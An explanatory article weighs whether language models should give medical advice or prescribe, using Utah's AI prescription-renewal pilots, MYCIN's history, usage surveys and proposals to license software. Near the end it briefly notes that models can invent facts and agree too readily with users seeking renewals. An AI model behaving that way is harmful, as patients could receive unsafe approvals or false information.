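# Should language models give medical advice or prescribe treatment?

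## Medical advice, prescriptions and the use of language models today

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions and converses in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are among the most widely used. Patients ask such models what a test result means or whether a pain needs a doctor. Clinicians (anyone licensed to treat patients) ask them which drug to choose. How much authority the models should have is now a practical question. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues found in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) that the models outscore physicians on written cases, and the US state of Utah is testing software that renews prescriptions.

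Patients and clinicians use two kinds of product. A general model answers from patterns it learned in training, and some versions also search the web. A clinical tool first searches a collection of guidelines, journal articles or drug references, then gives the question and the relevant passages to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. A general model asked about a blood pressure target may repeat a guideline that its publishers have since replaced, while a clinical tool should find the current one. However, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a summary for Swiss physicians of a large study of one such tool, the editorial published with the study warned that an answer can cite a source but misread it, or cite one that does not apply to the patient.

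### From explaining a result to starting a drug

"Medical advice" covers acts with very different consequences. The table orders these acts from least to most consequential, using the example of a 41-year-old woman whose home monitor shows a blood pressure of 152/94.

| Act | In her case | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a result | The model explains what the two numbers measure and that both exceed the usual US threshold of 130/80. | She understands her reading better, or worse. Her treatment stays the same. |
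| Triage (deciding how urgently a person needs care and where) | One evening the monitor shows 190/124 and her chest hurts. The model tells her to call an ambulance. | She calls or stays at home. Advice to seek less urgent care than she needs is under-triage. |
| Differential diagnosis (the conditions that could explain her symptoms) | Most high blood pressure has no single cause, but the model lists kidney disease, a hormone disorder, sleep apnoea and the ibuprofen she takes for her back. | The list steers her tests. A cause missing from it may stay undiscovered. |
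| Management plan (tests, drugs, referrals, advice and follow-up) | The model proposes more home readings, a check of her kidneys and potassium, less salt, treatment with the common drug lisinopril, and another blood test some weeks later. | Her care takes a direction, provided that someone with the authority orders the tests and the drug. |
| Renewal (a new authorisation to continue a drug) | A year later her lisinopril is running out. Software authorises another 90 days. | She goes on taking a drug that she has tolerated, whether or not it still suits her. |
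| Initial prescription (an authorisation to start a drug) | She has never taken lisinopril. Software authorises the first supply. | She takes a drug to which nobody has yet seen her react. |

The order reflects how directly an answer turns into treatment, not how severe the worst error could be. Mistaking a heart attack for indigestion can kill a patient faster than renewing the wrong tablet. Even explaining a result can be serious, since explaining a pathology report may mean telling someone that she has cancer. Physicians seem to agree. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' society, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). In it, 68% of those who answered the question were content for patients to ask AI about medications and side effects at least sometimes, but 49% would rarely or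 never want patients to use it to interpret pathology results.

A management plan consists of separate decisions, any of which can be wrong. For the safety test in *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used real requests for specialist advice and broke management plans into single actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting a five-day course of a named antibiotic. Specialists judged the benefit and harm of each action. This scoring distinguishes two kinds of harm. Harm of commission comes from doing something wrong, as when a physician gives a pregnant woman lisinopril, which can injure the fetus. Harm of omission comes from leaving out something needed, such as the blood test that would have shown her potassium rising.

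Renewing a prescription is often clerical work, but it differs from a refill, which draws on an authorisation the prescriber has already given. Whoever renews it has to check what has changed since the last prescription. The woman may have become pregnant, developed kidney disease or begun taking potassium supplements, and any of these can make a suitable drug dangerous. Refusing also carries a risk, because her blood pressure will rise again once the tablets run out. Whoever writes an initial prescription faces the same questions with less information, because no earlier clinician has judged the drug right for her and she has not already taken it for a year without problems.

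### What a prescription does

A prescription names the patient, the drug, the dose and the quantity, and it authorises a pharmacist to dispense what the patient could not lawfully buy without it. In the United States, federal law requires a prescription for drugs that are unsafe to take without a licensed practitioner's supervision, and state law largely determines which practitioners may prescribe.

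A prescription also makes a named person answerable. If the woman's face and throat swell after her first lisinopril tablet, a rare but known reaction, and her record shows the same reaction to a similar drug, she or her family can sue the prescriber, and a licensing board can discipline them. The pharmacist has a separate duty to check the prescription and may refuse to fill it. A legislature could give software the power to prescribe by rewriting a rule, but answerability is harder to transfer, because software has no licence to lose and no money to compensate a patient.

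It therefore matters who reviews a model's output before it affects the patient. When a model advises a patient directly, a clinician may never see the exchange. The woman cannot obtain lisinopril this way, but she can stop taking it on a model's advice, or buy more ibuprofen. When a model advises a clinician, it serves as clinical decision support, and the clinician weighs the suggestion and makes the decision. In supervised prescribing, the software drafts prescriptions and a clinician approves each one before it takes effect. In autonomous prescribing, prescriptions take effect without anyone approving them first. A company whose physicians check a sample of prescriptions after pharmacists have filled them is still running an autonomous system, because the review comes too late to stop those prescriptions.

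### Computer advice before language models

The idea of computer advice in medicine is almost as old as the commercial computer. Ledley and Lusted (1959), in *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, used symbolic logic, probability and value theory to describe how physicians reason. Brodeur and colleagues credit that paper with proposing to evaluate diagnostic computers on clinical cases, which is still the standard method. In a second paper, *The Use of Electronic Computers to Aid in Medical Diagnosis* (1959), Ledley and Lusted already distinguished success on cases from success in practice, cautioning that much work remained in trying the methods "under practical conditions".

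MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, advised physicians on antibiotics, first for blood infections and later for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. It relied on rules drawn from specialists' experience, published case series and hospital records. The task was hard because physicians treating meningitis often have to choose a drug before the laboratory has identified the microbe.

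Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten difficult meningitis cases. They gave the same written summaries to MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a fellow in the specialty, a resident and a medical student, and added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all ten prescriptions for each case, without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer. The judges found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time. The five faculty specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, averaging 55.5%, and the treatment actually given scored 57.5%.

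MYCIN narrowly came first, with 52 favourable judgements out of 80, compared with 50 for the best faculty member. Its recommendations always covered the microbe responsible, as did those of three faculty members and the treatments given by the patients' own physicians. Those physicians had often used several broad drugs at once, while MYCIN prescribed more sparingly. In the three cases where it did not receive a majority of favourable judgements, MYCIN had chosen penicillin alone, and many judges preferred a pair of drugs. Disagreements among the judges help to explain why even the top score was only 65%. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases are few, and nobody treated a patient on the program's advice in this test.

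MYCIN never entered routine care, for reasons its developers gave in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. Two physicians central to the project were leaving Stanford, money for extending the program's knowledge was hard to find, and the team had grown more interested in building a better system. The deciding reason, by their account, was that physicians would not have put up with it. Most were satisfied with the way they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, a physician would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on another Stanford computer. On a busy day this could have taken half an hour or an hour. The developers did not list legal implications among the barriers, though Yu and colleagues had listed them among the open questions. Active work on the program had stopped by late 1978,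 and within five years new antibiotics had made much of its knowledge obsolete.

### Who consults models now

Most of those obstacles no longer exist. Physicians using MYCIN could enter a fact only when the program prompted them for it, whereas users can type any description into a language model on a phone and get a reply in seconds. Retrieval partly solves the problem of outdated knowledge.

The largest figure for patients comes from an OpenAI report described in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). According to the report, more than 40 million people worldwide use ChatGPT for health information every day, and over 5% of all messages to ChatGPT concern health care. The 40 million includes people who want help with a hospital bill or an insurance plan, as well as those seeking medical advice.

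Polls of US adults suggest more modest use and give more detail. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in March that 32% had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). In its June poll, 29% used AI tools or chatbots for this purpose at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier (KFF, 2026). The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 adults later that month about eight specific reasons for using chatbots for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that 34% had at least one of these reasons. The three 2026 percentages are close, but the questions differ in period and wording, so the gaps between them are not good evidence of a trend.

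Pew found that 25% of all adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments, 20% to help them understand laboratory results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Almost all of these users call the information at least somewhat helpful, but this measures their satisfaction, not the information's accuracy. KFF reported that about one in five people who use AI for health name cost or access as a major reason, and that this share is higher among the young and the poor. But in Pew's survey, upper-income adults were more likely to be users (48%) than those with lower incomes (28%).

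Patients rarely tell their doctors that they use AI. In the AMA's survey, 30% of physicians believed that most of their patients were probably using it, while 29% said no patient had ever mentioned it.

Physicians' use is harder to measure, because "using AI" may only mean letting software write up a visit. The AMA's figure of 81% counts "awareness or use". It includes 72% of respondents who had at least one AI application in their practice and 9% who were unsure which ones their practice offered. The most common application was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. By November, more than half of US physicians were using AI daily, according to a Doximity survey reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026). Doximity is a professional network for physicians that also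 offers AI tools.

Usage logs avoid the weaknesses of self-report. A study published in *JAMA* in October 2026 examined OpenEvidence, a clinical tool that answers with citations. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, the study covered 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who submitted 270 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, according to the Swiss summary, and the logs cover only one product.

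According to the Swiss summary, these clinicians asked about treatment (33.1% of questions) more often than diagnosis (13.9%), although most published evaluations of such tools have focused on diagnosis and examination questions. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the physician's own field, where a wrong answer is hardest to spot. The logs do not record whether the answers were right or what happened to the patients.

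## The case for letting software prescribe within limits

Supporters of software prescribing have begun with renewals. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce announced the first US state programme that legally allows an AI system to take part in renewal decisions. Doctronic's chatbot renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions. Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic, has a similar agreement that covers drugs for conditions such as anxiety and depression. Neither company's software may start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid.

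Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy supervises both pilots under regulatory mitigation agreements, contracts that relax specified rules for one AI product for a limited time. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes such an agreement as a decision that a use "is worth studying under supervision" and says it is not approval of the product.

The companies hope to go further. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026), Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle named strep throat and recurrent urinary infections as candidates for AI prescribing. Utah already allows another company, Nolla Health, to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams, with physicians approving every prescription at first. In October the state approved three pilots that could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review,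 as Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*.

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would change federal law to let AI count as a practitioner eligible to prescribe a drug on two conditions. A state statute must authorise the AI to prescribe that drug, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must have approved, cleared or authorised the AI under its rules for medical devices or emergency use. The bill lists no eligible drugs and does not require a physician's review, so the states and the FDA would set the limits. Doctronic would probably have failed the FDA condition this summer, since an FDA spokesperson said that the agency had authorised no AI chatbot, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*.

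Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill in January 2025, after identical versions failed in 2021 and 2023. His reasons, collected in *Congressman Introduces Bill That Would Allow AI To Replace Your Doctor* (2025) on his office's website, are largely financial. He argues that AI could cut health spending by 5% to 10%, and he also complains that technology is moving "much faster than our regulatory rules". LegisLetter's *H.R. 238* listed no cosponsors in April 2026 and no action since the bill went to committee. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

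### Patients who cannot get a renewal

Supporters' most immediate argument is that many patients have nobody to ask. In a policy memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The memorandum's national figures range from 9.7% to 25%, partly because the lower comes from a survey about having a usual place to go for care and the higher from one about having a primary care doctor. Even people who have a doctor may wait. Doctronic cites an average of 26 days for a new-patient appointment in major US cities, according to Medical Economics (2026), whereas Pavelle says his company's renewals almost always take less than 30 minutes.

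*As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Margaret Busse, who heads the Utah Department of Commerce, as saying that "we desperately need technological solutions" to bring costs down. Both companies also expect physicians to spend the time they save on patients with harder problems.

However, a renewal helps only someone who already has a prescription, and many of the people with the worst access do not. In Health Tech World's *Startup cleared to use AI for prescribing psychiatric meds*, Legion's president, Arthur MacWaters, called its pilot programme essential for "hundreds of thousands of Utahns living in underserved areas". But PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that a patient must be stable and already on a treatment plan with a licensed psychiatrist. Someone who has never found a psychiatrist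 benefits only if clinicians use the time Legion saves them to take on new patients. The access argument is therefore stronger for initial prescriptions, where the software would have less information about the patient.

Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, sees little risk in the renewals themselves. He worries that patients on Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes, will get software while wealthier patients keep long visits with a doctor. He also asks whether a company that sells to insurers will put patients' health or drug spending first.

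Supporters also question the critics' motives. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank whose model legislation is the basis for many state bills to license AI medical services, told the Associated Press that opposition reflects "economic interests" and fears about jobs, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Economic interests don't determine whether the renewals are safe, but the companies have them too. On Y Combinator's *Legion Health* page, the clinic's founders promise to reduce clinical labour costs by shifting the industry's economics "from humans to tokens", the units of text in which AI companies usually charge for their models.

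### The estimate of 125,000 deaths

Utah's office also points to the harm patients suffer when they stop taking drugs they need. It cites an estimate that links non-adherence, the failure to take a drug as prescribed, to about 125,000 US deaths a year and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending. The office argues that any safety analysis must count the harm that easier renewals would prevent as well as the harm they might cause.

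That principle is sound, but the number of deaths has no traceable source. The memorandum cites a 2014 review by Iuga and McGuire, yet the figure was already circulating in 2009. Katrina Firlik, a neurosurgeon, was then starting a company to improve adherence and wanted the figure for her pitch to investors. In *The unstoppable momentum of a medical fact with no source* (KevinMD, 2022), she describes tracing it through a series of papers that each cited another secondary source, ending at a volume of federal death statistics that does not mention non-adherence. Non-adherence is not an accepted cause of death on death certificates. Firlik used the figure anyway, partly because her competitors did. She has since dropped it, although she suspects the true number is higher.

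Other estimates at least have a stated scope. *Health and Economic Burden of Poor Medication Adherence in the United States* attributes 37,000 deaths a year from coronary heart disease to poor adherence with drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of poor adherence. A much larger figure of 275,689 deaths, which Pharmacy Times discusses in *Does Nonadherence Really Cost the Health Care System $300 Billion Annually*, covers every way drug treatment falls short, not only non-adherence.

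People who take their tablets faithfully also tend to look after themselves in other ways, which complicates all such estimates. *The Benefits and Risks of Adherence to Medical Therapy* (Scialli, Saavedra and Fugh-Berman) describes a trial of heart drugs in which patients who took clofibrate regularly survived longer than those who did not. Patients who took a placebo regularly had a similar advantage. A simple comparison of adherent and non-adherent patients therefore exaggerates the drugs' effect.

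Faster renewal could prevent only some of these deaths. Neiman, Ruppar and colleagues (2017), in *CDC Grand Rounds*, report that about one in five new prescriptions is never filled and that patients take roughly half of the rest incorrectly. Patients stop because of cost, side effects, doubts about the drug or forgetfulness. In one survey that Scialli and colleagues cite, almost 17% of US respondents aged 55 or older had gone without medication because of its cost, and renewal by chatbot does not make a drug cheaper. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the cost of non-adherence to patients' inability to get renewals, but gives no source. Some patients surely come to harm when their tablets run out, but the evidence does not show how many lives software renewals would save.

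### How people renew prescriptions now

Critics of the Doctronic pilot object that the software can renew a drug without seeing the patient's full medical record. It relies on the patient's answers and on pharmacy dispensing data from Surescripts, a national network. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replies that pharmacists and clinicians often renew prescriptions with no better information, so requiring a full record would hold software to a "standard not currently met by several conventional channels". Most states let a pharmacist supply a patient's regular medication when the prescriber cannot be reached. In Utah the pharmacist may dispense 30 days' worth, or as much as last time, without the prescriber's authorisation. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients their clinicians have never met. In ordinary practices, a covering clinician may work through a queue of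 requests with little review of recent tests, although the office admits that national data on this are limited.

The best reply, found in the same memorandum, is that physicians and pharmacists have information that an exchange of typed messages doesn't provide. A physician in an emergency department examines the patient and sees current vital signs. A pharmacist talks to the customer face to face, knows which drugs the pharmacy has supplied and may remember the person. The office also concedes that missing information matters most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic renews. A critic quoted in Drug Topics (2026) observed that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone requesting lisinopril, while Doctronic's system cannot. The 41-year-old woman in the earlier example owns a monitor and could report her readings, but many patients could not.

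The office answers that the formulary, the list of drugs the software may renew, leaves out those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum it proposed requiring recent laboratory results before the software renews certain blood thinners, and a blood test for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and has since removed it. The original list evidently included drugs for which a fuller record would have mattered.

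The Utah Medical Board (2026) rejects the premise that limited information is enough for anyone to renew a prescription. Its members wrote that every refill requires reassessment, and that patients who go without it may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. If they are right, careless approvals in a crowded queue should be corrected and are a poor benchmark for software. The office's comparison shows that the state would be inconsistent if it required a complete record only from software, but it doesn't show that renewing without one is safe.

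### The same checks every time

Software can ask every patient the same questions, while a clinician with forty requests left may skip one. Doctronic's chatbot asks about symptoms, other drugs and changes in medical history, and the company also checks for dangerous drug combinations. Legion's service sends the request to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, mania or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*. For the blood thinners, Utah's office wants a fixed set of questions before each renewal, covering unusual bruising, blood in the urine, recent use of aspirin and planned operations. Any "yes" would send the request to a physician.

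But software applies only the checks that somebody has designed, and many of them depend on what the patient types. A woman who does not know that her kidneys are failing will truthfully answer that nothing has changed. Some patients may also lie. *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (Axios, 2026) reports critics' concern that people with addictions could manipulate the system. If the software omits a question, it does so for every patient, while a tired clinician's lapses vary from case to case. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Nolan that even routine care requires the ability to recognise "when something isn't routine at all".

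Doctronic's main evidence of its software's judgement is its claim that the system matches human clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. Utah's spokesperson repeated the figure as more than 99% and attributed it to the company's data. It comes from a company study of urgent-care telehealth cases, released in July 2025. The study compared 500 cases, according to Techdatorom's *Utah becomes first state to pilot AI for prescription renewals*, so the software's treatment plan differed from the clinician's in about four.

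The software's diagnosis matched the clinician's in only four cases out of five, so in roughly a fifth of cases the plans must have matched even though the diagnoses did not. This may be harmless, since rest and fluids suit many viral infections, but the study may also have counted loosely similar plans as matches.

Agreement at this level suggests that the software seldom proposes something a clinician would find strange for a common, short-term complaint. It does not show whether the software or the clinician was right when they differed, or whether both were wrong when they agreed. The study also did not test renewals, where the danger is that something has changed since the last prescription.

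A program can also have a high rate of agreement with physicians and still miss every dangerous case. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 renewal requests are safe and ten are dangerous. A program that approved everything would agree with a perfect physician 99% of the time and stop none of the ten. Whyte objects that small error rates add up. Doctronic expected tens of thousands of patients in its first year. If 20,000 of them each requested one renewal, a 0.8% disagreement rate would affect 160 decisions. Some of those disagreements would be trivial, but others might matter.

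### Compared with what?

Despite his reservations, Downing told Managed Healthcare Executive that he welcomes "anything that stops people from falling off their chronic meds" for lack of an appointment. A patient whose lisinopril runs out six weeks before her next visit may have to choose between a chatbot and no tablets. An imperfect renewal could well be safer for her, and a regulator who compares the chatbot only with a careful physician will miss that benefit. This is the supporters' strongest argument because it holds even if the software is worse than a good doctor.

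The comparison holds only for people who would otherwise go without. Suppose 1,000 people use the service, and without it 200 would have run out of their drug and 800 would have got it from their own physician. The 200 benefit if an unsupervised renewal is safer than a lapse. The 800 gain convenience, but some may miss a conversation or a blood pressure reading that would have exposed a problem. Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their physicians about a renewal, though it limits how many renewals they can get in a row. Utah's office acknowledges that it does not know how people who choose the service differ from other patients, and without knowing that, nobody can calculate whether the service does more good than harm.

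Patients could also have better alternatives than no care at all. A state could give pharmacists more authority to renew prescriptions, as the critic in Drug Topics wants. Utah's office considered requiring Doctronic either to retrieve a patient's record from another provider or to give the patient a free telehealth appointment with a clinician. It decided against a strict rule because some patients have no earlier provider and others would refuse the appointment. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage both options and record why patients decline them, which would help show how many turned down a workable alternative.

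## The case for keeping the decision with a clinician, permanently or until trials are done

Medical boards and physicians' societies oppose autonomous prescribing mainly because they believe the decision belongs to a licensed person. Some health policy researchers oppose it for now, because no software has passed the tests they would require first. Both groups criticise the same Utah pilot, often in similar words, but a successful trial would satisfy the researchers and might not change the position of the boards and societies.

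### The Utah board's letter and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board, eight physicians and three physician assistants, recommended that the state suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They argued that whoever authorises a refill may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Doctronic's software is not allowed to change a dose, so if the woman taking lisinopril now needs 20 mg instead of 10, it can only continue the wrong dose or pass her to a physician.

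The members also complained that they learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, speaking only for himself, said officials had in effect told its members "you don't have a say in it", according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The article also reports that five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversee the programme. The letter's signatories accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to protect patients, but offered to help it find safe uses for AI.

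The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Mark Steinagel, who directs professional licensing, and Zach Boyd, who directs the AI policy office, wrote that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second phase, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the software issues it, and in the third, clinicians check only a random sample. Doctronic must show consistent safety before it moves on, and the state can change or cancel the pilot. Steinagel and Boyd added that the software must refer complex or contradictory cases to a physician, that patients and pharmacists can always ask for one, and that the state has no financial interest in the result.

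This answers the board only for the first phase, because the second phase is already autonomous prescribing. Physicians who approve every renewal may well keep patients safe, but their presence cannot show that the software would be safe without them.

Steinagel and Boyd replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that it incorporated many of their suggestions. They reminded the board that its role is advisory, and objected that Utah's open-meetings law allows the board to issue such letters only through public meetings. They also invited the members to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals. Leaving the board out did not make the software unsafe, but the state may have missed some useful criticism. The AI office proposed its corrections to the formulary, including the removal of flecainide, sixteen days after the letter, so the review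 before launch had not fixed those problems.

### What the physicians' societies ask for

In a June letter to the board, the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members in internal medicine, and its Utah chapter pointed out that a refill request can itself reveal a worsening illness. Someone with asthma who asks for a new inhaler weeks early may be having trouble breathing, and a clinician who merely approves the request misses a chance to treat them. Designers could build software to notice the early request too.

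The college also says the rate of agreement between software and physicians is not sufficient proof of safety. It wants independent, peer-reviewed studies in varied clinics that measure missed problems, medication errors, renewals wrongly approved or refused, and unequal effects on underserved patients. It notes that physicians reviewing Doctronic's work had rejected some renewals that the software approved, or had asked for more information. Those cases show that physician review had an effect, but they are weaker evidence of danger, because the college doesn't say how many there were or indicate whether the renewals would have harmed a patient.

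The college opposes autonomous renewals "unless and until" there is good evidence and "appropriate physician oversight". The first condition sounds like a demand for trials, but the second is ambiguous. If a physician must approve each renewal, no evidence could satisfy the college, because the renewals would not be autonomous. If regular audits are enough, its position is close to the researchers'.

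*Reference Committee B*, a collection of papers for the American Medical Association's June meeting, includes the AMA's existing policy that a "qualified human" should, with few exceptions, be able to override AI in medical decisions. The AMA defines this human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. Texas delegates wanted the AMA to go further and seek laws prohibiting AI from prescribing independently. At the meeting, delegates adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026).

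The AMA held this position for the rest of the year. Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that the AMA insisted, in a framework published in August, that doctors remain central to patient care. That month it also supported a draft statement by Washington state's medical commission that AI cannot hold a medical licence. In November it published *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, which presents new AMA policy that excludes AI.

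Other AMA statements leave more room for autonomous AI. According to *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026), the June delegates also told the association to study how such AI should be regulated and licensed. *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) describes the association's October framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. The framework makes any clinical authority for these systems depend on evidence. Existing AMA policy also requires developers of autonomous systems for diagnosis and treatment to accept liability and carry insurance, which would be pointless if such systems were never to exist. The AMA plainly rules out a physician's licence for software, but it seems less settled on whether evidence could justify some narrower authority.

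Both societies also want it to be clear who answers for mistakes, but the AMA's objections to a proposal from Washington's commission complicate its case. The commission's second draft would hold physicians fully responsible for any harm from an AI tool they use, even if an employer had imposed the tool or the tool had failed. The *State Advocacy Update* (2026) reports that John Whyte, chief executive of the AMA, objected that this would treat AI differently from every other medical product. He warned that physicians would respond by using AI "as little as possible, or not at all". The AMA would place responsibility on whoever is best able to know about a risk and prevent it.

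That rule is reasonable, and few people would blame a surgeon for a hidden fault in a pacemaker. But if a developer can be held responsible for faulty software that a physician uses, it could also be held responsible for software that works alone. Accountability is a good reason to decide who compensates patients before any software prescribes, but it does not by itself require a person to make every decision.

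The AMA's insistence on physicians is harder to defend on safety grounds, because nurse practitioners and physician assistants also prescribe. The AMA has also opposed unsupervised practice by nurse practitioners, so its stance on AI continues an older dispute over who may do a physician's work. Its position could reflect a wish to protect physicians' income or a sincere belief in the value of their training.

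### Authority that software would have to earn

In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, objects that Utah has given software an authority that people earn through years of education, supervised training, examinations and licensing. He does not oppose AI prescribing in principle, and he accepts that renewing a stable prescription is less risky than diagnosing a disease or performing surgery, and that the task suits automation.

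Bressman compares the situation with American medicine in the late nineteenth century, when unevenly trained practitioners competed to sell dubious remedies. States responded by licensing physicians. In 1910 the Flexner Report, a survey of North American medical schools, showed how much their teaching varied and led to common standards. States still issue the licences, but they rely on similar requirements that national bodies oversee. Bressman fears that AI is returning to the earlier arrangement, in which companies choose their own benchmarks, persuade a regulator that these are adequate, and promise to study performance after launch.

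This criticism is slightly unfair to Utah, because its pilot resembles the supervised training of a new doctor. The pilot limits which drugs the software may renew, begins with full physician review and can end at any time. The remaining disagreement is largely about who sets the standard the software must meet. Steinagel and Boyd require "consistent safety" before the second phase, but they gave the board no figure for it. Bressman wants a central authority to define the required competence, so that a company cannot negotiate an easier test in another state.

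Other researchers want prospective trials, which enrol patients first and then record what happens to them. Brodeur and colleagues saw the models' high scores on written cases as a reason to run such trials.

### How a licence for software would work

The FDA reviews medical AI as a device. This suits a program with one narrow task, such as classifying lung lesions on a scan. But a language model can interpret a blood test, suggest a dose and counsel the patient in a single conversation, which looks more like a clinician's work. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) therefore proposed licensing such models much as states license clinicians, although it said that independent practice "may still be a stretch". The table is based on a comparison published by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

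| Part of the licence | For a clinician | For software |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | An accredited degree and national board examinations | Technical tests of each competence that the licence will cover |
| Supervised practice | A period of clinical training under supervision | A supervised pilot in accredited health systems, the software's "residency" |
| Scope | Approved services and patient groups, with supervision agreements for some professions | Approved functions, patient groups and degree of autonomy |
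| Local permission | A hospital grants privileges and can suspend them | A hospital's AI committee checks the software on site and can switch it off |
| Continuing checks | Further education and periodic assessments | A yearly rerun of updated tests, with reports on clinical performance |
| Discipline | A medical board can fine, retrain, suspend or strike off | A digital board can impose probation, order changes, or suspend or revoke the licence |

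The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for harm under a restricted licence or on riskier tasks, while the developer would be liable where the software worked more independently, as it might on low-risk tasks. Someone harmed after renewing lisinopril through fully autonomous software could then sue the developer, which addresses part of the physicians' societies' concern.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar proposal in *JAMA* in April 2026. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman described how it might work in a rural clinic that had lost most of its physicians. The software would first have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination and on any relevant specialty examination. The clinic would then use it with a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its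 cases. If it did well, it would receive a licence for one or two years.

In Bergman's example, the licensed software takes histories and recommends next steps but cannot prescribe without a clinician. He includes this limit on prescribing, the power Utah chose to test first, even though he argues that software which only assists clinicians can never expand care beyond what the available clinicians can supervise. In his view, only systems working largely alone could make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians.

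The examination may be the weakest part of his plan. Leading models do so well on written tests that a pass mark at the human median would exclude few of them. Bressman considers a board-style examination no longer meaningful for them. A model can pass and still invent facts, agree too readily with the user, fail on an unusual case or give different answers to the same question. Agreeing too readily matters especially for renewals, because the person asking for one usually wants it approved. Most of the useful evidence would have to come from the supervised period.

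### Where the comparison with a clinician fails

A physician changes little in the month after she passes her examinations, but a developer can replace a model overnight. Suppose a board licenses software in January to renew prescriptions for blood pressure drugs, and in March the developer installs a newer model that scores better on average but generates fewer questions about kidney disease. If the board repeated its tests once a year, patients could use the new version for ten months before an examiner looked at it. If every change required a new licence, the developer might put off repairing known faults. Disciplinary action has the same problem, because a board that orders a change to a faulty model creates a version that has not passed an examination.

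The AMA's June policy on the software that insurers use to review claims contains a possible remedy. The AMA wants audits whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly, Physicians Practice reported. A licensing board could adopt the same rule for prescribing software, but it would still have to decide which changes are significant. A small edit to a model's instructions can sometimes alter its answers more than a large technical upgrade.

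It is also unclear what the board would license. According to CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, Bressman and his colleagues would give the licence to the base model, the general system on which other companies build products. But one company may supply that model, another may train it further, and a third may connect it to patients' records. A fault can enter at any stage. Bergman told Penn LDI that clinical risk arises where an organisation uses a model, and he wants each health system to test software on its own patients. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system for a life-threatening reaction to infection, to show that a vendor's good results may not hold elsewhere.

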